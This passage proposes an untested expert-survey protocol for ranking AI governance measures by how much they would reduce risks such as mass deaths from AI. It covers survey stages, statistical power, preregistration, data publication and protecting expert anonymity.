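The protocol below is a proposal based on this evidence, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Experts answer questions about one harm, such as AI causing more than a million deaths by the end of 2036. They assume that current law stays in force, that the government adds only the measure in question, and that a regulator with a stated budget and powers enforces that measure.

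| Stage | What each expert does | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Reads concrete definitions of all 30 measures and makes three practice estimates about rules with known effects | Different imagined measures, little sense of the range |
| Baseline | Estimates the probability of the harm under current law | Confusing the size of the danger with the effect of a measure |
| Main estimates | Estimates the effects of ten random measures and one implausible measure, in random order on separate screens | Fatigue, order effects, repeated answers |
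| Second criterion | Rates the political feasibility of the same measures | Halo between criteria |
| Choice | Picks the best five of all 30 measures | Ties among the leaders |
| One week later | Repeats two estimates, then answers questions about enforcement and general support | Noise, influence of attitudes |

For each main estimate, the expert chooses "lowers the risk", "no effect", "raises the risk" or "don't know", then gives the relative change as a percentage with a likely range. Each expert also explains the mechanism in a sentence or two. A random half do this before giving the number and the other half afterwards, to test whether explaining first changes the answers. With 30 experts in each half, the test could reliably detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations. Experts can return to earlier screens and revise their answers.

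Software allocates the measures so that 20 experts rate each one and about six rate any pair. If answers have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points after the model adjusts for each expert's tendency to rate high or low, the difference between two measures will have a standard error of about 5 points. The survey could distinguish a 30% cut from a 10% cut, but not from a 25% cut. If all 60 experts rated the ten leading measures in a second round, the standard error of the difference between any two of them would fall to about 2.7 points.

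The implausible measure could be labels on AI-generated advertisements. The repeated estimates give 120 pairs of answers for measuring noise.

The researchers publish their planned analysis before collecting any data. They do not standardise the ratings, and their main results are the raw medians and the multilevel estimates, shown side by side with margins of error. For every measure, they also report how many experts expected no effect or an increase in risk.

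The researchers then publish the full questionnaire and a file with one row for each answer. Each row gives a random code for the expert, the measure, its position in the sequence, the estimate and range, the time taken, and whether the answer was a repeat. A second table, linked by the same codes, gives each expert's baseline, general support, view of enforcement, and assigned half of the experiment. With these files, anyone can calculate the spread of each expert's answers, the share of identical answers, the reliability of the measures' ranking, and the link between ratings and general support. Published averages allow only a rough estimate of the ranking's reliability.

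The written mechanisms are worth publishing too, because they show what each estimate depends on. But AI governance is a small field, and a comment about "my time at the regulator" could identify its author. The researchers therefore leave employers and job titles out of the files, release the comments under separate codes, and let experts edit their comments before release. Experts learn about the planned release before agreeing to take part, because some may answer differently or decline if they know colleagues can study their answers.
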